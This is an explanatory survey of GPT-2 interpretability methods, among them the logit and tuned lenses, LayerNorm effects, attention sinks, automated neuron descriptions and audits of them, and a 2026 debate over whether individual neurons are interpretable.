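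Vocabulary lists are least useful for polysemantic neurons, whose lists mix several subjects. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that splits such a neuron using only its weights. It looks for a direction close to the neuron's weight vector that gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. It then excludes those tokens and searches again, 50 times per vector.

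The tests of ROTATE used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, not GPT-2. A language model described each direction and wrote texts that did or didn't match the description. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more. ROTATE's directions scored 0.46 to 0.71 on average, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on activations. Random directions scored 0.17 to 0.25. ROTATE finds its directions without any text, but the language model also saw passages that matched each direction when describing it. The method should work on GPT-2's simpler MLPs, though these experiments don't show how well.

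### The division in LayerNorm

All these lists leave out LayerNorm's division by σ, which Elhage and colleagues had also set aside as a "variable scaling". It is the first obstacle to reading the weights. With the other parts of the final LayerNorm merged into the unembedding, a neuron's contribution to a logit is

m_i (e_w · v_i) / σ

Dividing by σ doesn't change the order of the tokens on a neuron's list, but it does change the effect of removing the neuron. Suppose a neuron contributes 2 to a logit of 10 and σ is 1. If σ stayed fixed, removing the neuron would lower the logit by 2. But if removing it also lowers σ to 0.9, the remaining 8 becomes 8/0.9 ≈ 8.9, and the logit falls by only 1.1.

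Some neurons work mainly through this division. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) studied neurons with unusually large weights that barely favour any token over another. When active, these neurons increase σ, which shrinks all the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. A list of the tokens these neurons promote would not show this effect.

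In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) tried to remove the problem by replacing σ with a constant. This is plausible because σ is fairly similar at most positions, apart from the first token and end-of-text markers. Making the change everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair, so Heimersheim removed the LayerNorms one at a time and trained the model a little after each step. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

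The best version without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is like training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes. They added a penalty during training that keeps σ similar across positions, without which the method had failed on the larger models. The losses on OpenWebText were:

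| Model | Original | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The fair comparison is between the two models with extra training, since OpenWebText was also the text they trained on. More training did not close the gap. The XL model without LayerNorm also failed badly on the Pile, where its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although its median loss was only slightly higher. A few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident caused nearly all of the increase in average loss. When Baroni and colleagues left out Pile sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the loss was 2.40 for the XL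 model without LayerNorm and 2.37 for the original.

Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by holding σ fixed, as in the example above. In the original GPT-2 small, these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the typical effect. Without LayerNorm there is no σ, so the estimates are exact. Removing LayerNorm also disabled the confidence neurons. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activation of any of three such neurons with its average raised the loss, but in the version without LayerNorm it made no difference.

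Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, another common shortcut, more accurate on 480 prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a researcher replaced an activation with its value from another prompt. Many people had blamed LayerNorm for the errors in these estimates, but other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention, are probably responsible.

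The models without LayerNorm also differ internally from the originals. Their predictions are more confident, and in GPT-2 medium the vector at the first position no longer grows to many times the length of the others. Their weights explain GPT-2 only to the extent that the two work alike, and Heimersheim left open how far that is. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports similar losses at all four sizes when every LayerNorm except the final one is gradually removed. But the final LayerNorm still divides by σ, which rules out the exact logit measurements.

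### Interference weights

Even without LayerNorm, a large weight may not matter. The direct connection between two neurons in different layers is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector. GPT-2 small has about 623 million such pairs, five times its number of parameters, so training can't set each connection separately. Under superposition, strengthening a useful connection also changes many others that use overlapping directions. These changes do little harm when the two neurons are never active together, so training does little to undo them.

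Interference weights are connections that are useless or harmful by-products of this crowding. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that explaining a whole model from its weights may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (Anthropic, August 2026) measured interference weights in a trained transformer. Unlike GPT-2, the model had only one layer and no LayerNorm. It had 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features that were easier to read, taken from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million weights.

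They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when it is removed. For a weight *w* that feeds a token's logit,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where *s* is the activation of the weight's source and *p* is the probability of the token. A large weight therefore has almost no effect if its source is rarely active, or if the token is never plausible when it is.

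For example, to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. Size isn't always misleading, though, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful and led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

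Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, far more than the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though many only very slightly. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the benefit, but that is still 8 million weights. Finding them would mean measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which took too much computation even for this one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that progress will come from finding better units than tokens and transcoder features, not from better ways of filtering.

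GPT-2 small probably has the same problem, and perhaps a worse one. It fits 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the Anthropic model. This is only an inference from the sizes, and GPT-2's extra layers and LayerNorms could change the result in either direction.

### Possible effects and actual effects

Weights can establish that something holds for every input, which no sample of text can do. For example, whenever the " an" neuron has a positive activation, its direct effect is to favour " an" over " a". If one neuron's output vector is at right angles to another's input vector, the first can't directly affect the second in any text, except through the σ they share.

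A nonzero connection shows only that an effect is possible. How often the effect occurs, and whether other parts of the model cancel it, depend on the text people write. The effectiveness scores that exposed the "utions" weight came from running the model on 537 million tokens.

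## Watching a prediction form layer by layer

Running GPT-2 on text shows which of the effects its weights allow actually happen. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream vector at the last token, so that vector is a natural place to look. It has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a researcher can take it from any layer and apply the model's final step, which turns it into a prediction.

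### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) did this in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. With x_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ, it computes

LogitLens(x_ℓ) = W_U LayerNorm(x_ℓ)

using the final LayerNorm and the unembedding W_U. After the last layer, this is the model's real output. After an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if all the remaining layers added nothing.

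nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and listed the top token at every other layer. After "an aut", the top guess was at first "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was at first "million" and ended as a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". Guesses in the first few layers were sometimes nonsense. By the middle layers, the token that the model finally chose usually ranked high, even if it wasn't yet at the top.

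Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 XL correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. This happens because the word is stored at an earlier position, and the lens can't show it at the current position until an attention head has copied it there.

The lens rarely shows the token that the model has just read. After one layer, the vector already decodes to something closer to the final prediction than to the input. But the input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens.

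*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that, on 60 prompts, the median rank of GPT-2 small's final choice was 43 or better at every layer. Much of the high ranking at layer 0 comes from a fixed bonus that the final LayerNorm's β gives to common tokens, which the lens adds at every layer regardless of what the layer has computed. Subtracting this bonus worsened the median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

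The post was mainly a test of the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. This lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. It did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should be better at. The author is a self-described beginner who fitted the matrix on at most 150 sequences, so this is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens in general, but it does suggest that the logit lens suits GPT-2 unusually well.

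### The tuned lens

The logit lens works badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that its top prediction for BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens can also consistently favour some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

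The logit lens makes two assumptions that can fail. It treats the remaining layers as adding nothing, although their average contribution may be far from zero. It also assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer, although the model may gradually change how it represents things. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = W_U LayerNorm(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

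The vector compensates for the missing average contribution, and the matrix converts the layer's directions into those the unembedding uses. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix, and adjusts the matrix and vector to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, so encoding facts about language that the model lacks doesn't improve the lens's fit. For GPT-2 small, each layer's map has 768² + 768 = 590,592 numbers, compared with 38.6 million for a separate unembedding.

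Belrose and colleagues report much lower perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) with the tuned lens than with the logit lens across the models they tested. They show the improvement for GPT-2 only in charts and don't state its size. Since the logit lens already works fairly well on GPT-2, the case for the tuned lens's extra training is strongest for other models.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses to study GPT-2 XL and three larger models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. GPT-2 XL showed a similar trend. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top guesses. Function words such as "the" tended to become the top guess in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did.

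Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers guess common tokens and later layers refine those guesses. But if an early layer contained almost no useful information, a tuned lens could do no better than give every token its average frequency, which would also put common tokens on top. To test this, they retrained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates from the most common token, and that token still dominated the early guesses. This test doesn't remove the β bonus, so it's unclear how much of the "guess" in GPT-2 comes from the early layers. The bonus can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two Llama models in the study have no β and show a similar trend.

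### Splitting a logit into contributions

A lens shows the running total after each layer. Direct logit attribution shows what each component added to it. It extends the previous section's formula for a neuron's contribution to every vector *c* that makes up the final residual stream, including the outputs of heads and whole MLPs:

logit(w) = Σ_c (e_w · c) / σ + constant(w)

Each term in the sum is one component's contribution, and constant(w) is the token's fixed bonus or penalty. Using the difference between two tokens' rows of the unembedding gives each component's contribution to the difference between their logits. In the milk prompt, the contributions favour " Mary" by 4.04 in total, while the constants favour " John" by 1.30, leaving " Mary" ahead by 2.74.

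As an invented example, suppose the stream has only four numbers, *w*'s unembedding row is (3, 0, 0, 0), and its constant is zero.

| Component | Vector | e_w · c | Divided by σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, −1, −1) | 6 | 2 |
| Head | (4, −2, 0, −2) | 12 | 4 |
| MLP | (−1, −1, 0, 2) | −3 | −1 |
| **Sum** | **(5, −3, −1, −1)** | **15** | **5** |

The entries of the sum have mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 3. The contributions add up exactly to the logit of 5, and the head accounts for 4 of that. But removing the head also changes σ, as with the neuron in the previous section. The remaining vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), whose σ is 1, so the logit falls by only 2, to 3.

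Direct logit attribution holds σ fixed, which caused the large errors that Baroni and colleagues found in its estimates for heads in GPT-2 small. Such errors don't always change the conclusion. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared fixed-σ estimates for neurons in GPT-2 small with the measured effects of replacing the neurons' direct contributions, and the two differed only in magnitude.

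The method is also limited to direct contributions to the final vector. An induction head finds its match using information that a previous-token head wrote at an earlier position. The method doesn't count the previous-token head's contribution, even if the prediction depends on it.

### Growth across the layers

The residual stream vector grows much longer as it passes through the model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured its length in GPT-2 XL on a range of prompts. It grew by an average of about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over 48 layers.

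They favour the explanation that LayerNorm makes old information easier to drown out than to erase. Erasing a feature takes a vector that cancels it precisely, but later layers can drown it out just by writing larger vectors, because LayerNorm divides the stream by σ before each block reads it. At 4.5% growth per layer, a feature that nothing adds to or cancels loses half its relative size in about 16 layers.

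Raw sizes therefore can't be compared directly across layers. A head that writes a vector of length 10 in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL changes the residual stream by about the same proportion as one that writes a vector of length 2 in layer 4. Dividing each vector's length by the length of the stream at that layer makes the comparison fairer.

### A few very large activations

In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first position's vector grows mostly at a single early layer instead of gradually. Its length rises from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of the vectors at other positions.

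A few coordinates account for much of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size. In GPT-2, they found such values only at the first token. They also cite earlier work that found values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2 small, the coordinates responsible are 138, 378 and 447.

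These values are nearly constant, and the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its predictions collapsed. Setting them to their averages instead left its perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged at 5.47. Sun and colleagues did not repeat this test on GPT-2, but Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* reports that GPT-2 small also has outlier coordinates that persist across layers and tokens, and that zeroing such outliers increases the loss unusually much.

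The largest values in the raw activations hardly vary with the text, so they reveal little about it. They also distort cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way, which runs from −1 to 1. Two vectors that share only an outlier of 3,000 in one coordinate, with unrelated values of about 10 in size in the other 767, have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

The Jacobian lens experiment ran into this problem. With only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries kept, the lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But this version gave only nine different top predictions across 60 prompts, all generic filler, and the remaining entries traced back to two of the three outlier coordinates.

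### Attention to the first token

The outliers also partly explain why GPT-2's heads attend so heavily to the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. Across all heads in layers 3 to 10, 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a passage went to the first position. If attention were spread evenly, the figure would be about 3%.

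The cause lies in the query bias b_Q, a fixed vector that each head adds to every query. One part of the attention score to position *j* is

b_Q · (W_K x_j)

up to the usual division by 8. This part doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a large value at position *j* attracts attention from everywhere. The first layer's MLP turns the first position's embedding into a vector with very large values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In most heads, the key weights convert that vector into a key that lines up with b_Q. Other positions' keys tend to point away from it.

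Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part at a time:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three outlier coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

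GPT-2's heavy attention to the first token depends almost entirely on the token's position and hardly at all on its identity. The query biases and outlier coordinates explain only part of this effect, since much of the attention remains without them. Models without query biases, without MLPs or without position embeddings also attend heavily to the first token, so GPT-2's mechanism is one of several that training can produce.

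A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both the attention it receives and the size of its OV output, so high attention to the first token doesn't mean that the token provides anything useful. Suppose a head gives 56% of its attention to the first token and 5% to a name. If their OV outputs have lengths 1 and 20, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.56 and the name contributes one of length 1.

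Even a large contribution may carry no information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations contributed almost the same vector across positions and prompts, much like a fixed bias. They also trained small GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in each head. Most of the attention went to these, the massive activations disappeared, and the models performed as well as those without the addition. In GPT-2, then, a head that attends heavily to the first token may often be contributing nothing that depends on the text. Attention maps are easier to read with that token left out.

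### Information that the model may not use

All of these methods show what information someone can recover from an activation, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a lens with a suitable matrix could recover the input token from a direction that no later head or MLP uses.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions in the residual stream as the model does. They found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relied mostly on directions that also influenced the model's output.

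Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. They took the vector from a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence and put it into Pythia-6.9B while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the valid options reaching the top. The ranks of the input tokens in GPT-2 XL were not tested this way, so they show that the word "plasma" can be recovered from the middle layers but not that later layers read it from there.

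## Describing neurons one at a time

A neuron's activation is a single number, so we can ask what kind of text makes it large, which is a simpler question than we can ask about a residual stream vector. Answering it by hand for a whole model would take too long. Graduate students needed 8.5 minutes per neuron to read token lists in GPT-2 small, and at that rate the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take about 43,500 hours.

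In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. This remains the main attempt to describe all the neurons of a GPT-2 model.

### Explain, simulate, compare

The method has three steps. GPT-4 first sees passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then gets only the description and some new passages, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token. The last step compares the guesses *s* with the real activations *a* using the correlation coefficient:

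score = Σ (s − s̄)(a − ā) / √( Σ (s − s̄)² · Σ (a − ā)² )

where s̄ and ā are the averages. Perfect guesses score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Monday" and weakly to "Friday", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to days of the week.

| | The | meeting | moved | from | Monday | to | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
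| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 0.76. The guesses are too high overall, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores scale. The description loses some credit for "Friday" but gains a lot from the five words on which both rows are zero.

Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. At that level, by GPT-4's estimate, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, only 0.6% of the model's total. Most of them were not very interesting. The more interesting ones included neurons that respond to similes and one that responds to a break in a pattern.

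*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, points out that scores were also lower in later layers. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Average scores rose when more capable models wrote the descriptions, and asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its description also helped. But some neurons may have had no short description. The researchers also searched for directions that combine many neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to raise the score, and repeated.

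Even a perfect score would not measure a neuron's effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored 0.8 or higher. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description.

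On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit its description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons, so the descriptions are informative but imperfect.

Some neurons did not match their descriptions. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One for four-digit years activated on 1959 but not 2003, and one for reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not "herself".

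A high score can accompany a wrong description because of how Bills and colleagues chose the passages for scoring. Each score used only ten, five that strongly activated the neuron and five at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong passages all contain "2000", so GPT-4's guesses there are right. The mistake shows up only if a passage contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of random passages do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

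1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With *p* at one in a thousand, this is about 0.5%. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, yet half the phrases it covers don't activate the neuron. The calculation leaves out the chance that one of the strong passages also mentions 2001. That chance is probably higher, since years tend to appear together. But the general point holds for any description that is too broad in a way ordinary text rarely exposes. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't show which descriptions were better. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, though, and such a narrow range tends to hide any relationship.

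The audit was strict in that it counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, however slightly. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and faintly to hundreds of other words would have very low recall under this rule, even if the faint responses made no difference to the model.

The vagueness of English added to the problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta.

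Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of the descriptions. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then replaced the activations of a growing share of those neurons.

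On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Numbers were the one exception, and even there the descriptions did far worse than picking the neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by their activations accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

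### Neurons that separate training runs share

If a neuron has a real function, another model trained on the same text might develop a neuron with the same function. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such pairs in the separately trained copies of GPT-2, five small and five medium. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four copies of the same size.

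With so many neurons to choose from, some will match well by luck. To correct for this, the researchers also looked for the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted that correlation:

excess(i) = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons clearly had no close counterpart.

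Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, which is how a neuron that detects one specific thing should behave. To classify them, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variation each label explained. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few types:

| Type | What activates it | Where, or an example |
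|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or piece of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The place in the input, whatever the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the model |
| Topic | A subject or type of text | Places in Canada, or medical abstracts |

Many neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. The single-token type includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, and some letters have several. Duplicates could explain some of Huang and colleagues' results, because changing one neuron has little effect if others do the same thing.

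*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and reported that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating universal neurons raised the loss significantly, and ablating those in the first layer had the largest effect on the model's predictions.

The figures of 1.3% and 4.2% measure how often training produces the same individual neuron, not the share of neurons that anyone can understand. A neuron may have a clear function in one model that is spread across a group of neurons, or divided up differently, in another. Both percentages come from the most favourable case, where the copies share both a design and a training set.

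### Neurons with a clear effect

Some neurons are easier to identify by what they do than by what activates them. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, were, surprisingly, active far more often when the next token was in that set. They suggest that such a neuron activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and lowers the year's probability when other neurons have raised it too much.

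Some neurons switch attention heads off. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the OV output for the first token is 19 times smaller than for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token writes almost nothing. Neuron 4.3594 pushes head 5.0 to attend to the first token. Deleting the neuron's contribution made the head attend less to that token and write a larger vector.

To show the effect of the confidence neurons that increase LayerNorm's σ, Gurnee and colleagues forced the neurons' activations to high values, which may never occur on real text. Stolfo and colleagues instead set the activation of each of six such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small to its average. They did this once letting σ change and once holding it fixed. Holding σ fixed removed much of the effect on the loss for the confidence neurons but made little difference for 100 random neurons.

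These neurons can write large vectors without favouring any token because around a dozen directions have hardly any effect on the logits. The unembedding's singular values drop close to zero at about the 755th of 768. The neurons write almost entirely in those last directions, which lengthens the residual stream vector and so raises σ. In the milk prompt, a 25% rise in σ would cut the contributions' lead for " Mary" from 4.04 to 3.23 and leave the constants unchanged, so " Mary" would fall from 15 times as likely as " John" to 7 times as likely.

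The strongest of the six, neuron 11.2378, hedges against errors by lowering the model's confidence. It makes the loss slightly higher when the model is right and much lower when the model is confidently wrong. The effect is clearest on repeated text. When the researchers repeated a sequence of 100 tokens, GPT-2 small's predictions became very confident the second time. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%.

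The researchers also traced part of the neuron's input. Forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token greatly reduced the neuron's activation on the repeated text. Together, the results give a fairly full account of one neuron, including what activates it, which head is involved, and how it changes the prediction. A description based only on activating text would have left out the head and the effect on the prediction.

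The neuron for " an" in GPT-2 Large is a simpler case, because its output vector nearly reveals its function. It activates most strongly on tokens just before " an". Those tokens have little in common, so anyone looking for a shared theme in them would probably call the neuron polysemantic. However, a clean neuron doesn't guarantee good predictions. On the same 10 million tokens of text, " an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

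### The case for neurons in 2026

Results like those of Bills and Huang helped push researchers towards sparse autoencoders, which replace neurons with learned features. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Late that year, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

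The boldest version came from Cammarata, who had started the 2023 project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, three times the number that scored 0.8, so the measure must have been looser than that threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

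A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The term is hardly necessary for GPT-2's neurons because their negative activations are always tiny. Each of Qwen's neurons multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream, so its activation can be large with either sign, and each sign can have a different function.

Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons expanding from one starting point during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who sees only the end result, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay's percentages preliminary, since they depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam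 engines.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

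The researchers' AI agents ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and then substituted simulated ones, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

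The 95% isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 0.64 and 0.50. Random text rarely contains anything close to what a neuron detects, so the flawed description "the years 2000 and 2001" would probably pass a test on random text. The repair test is more demanding and partly addresses the complaint that descriptions have no bearing on what the model does.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons by their outputs. One of their examples, neuron 28.2760 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but both times it adds "John", which an automated description of its inputs didn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

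They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which may suit GPT-2 less well than the logit lens does. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

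The one systematic reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model may therefore have tidier neurons and still be harder to follow on any one token. The post also points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The reply addresses only how many neurons matter. Whether 90% of poles really have one job has yet to be tested.

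### The model, the tools or the criterion

The increase from 1.7% to 90% in three years could mean that newer models have cleaner neurons, that researchers have better tools, or that they now accept a lower standard. All three probably contribute.

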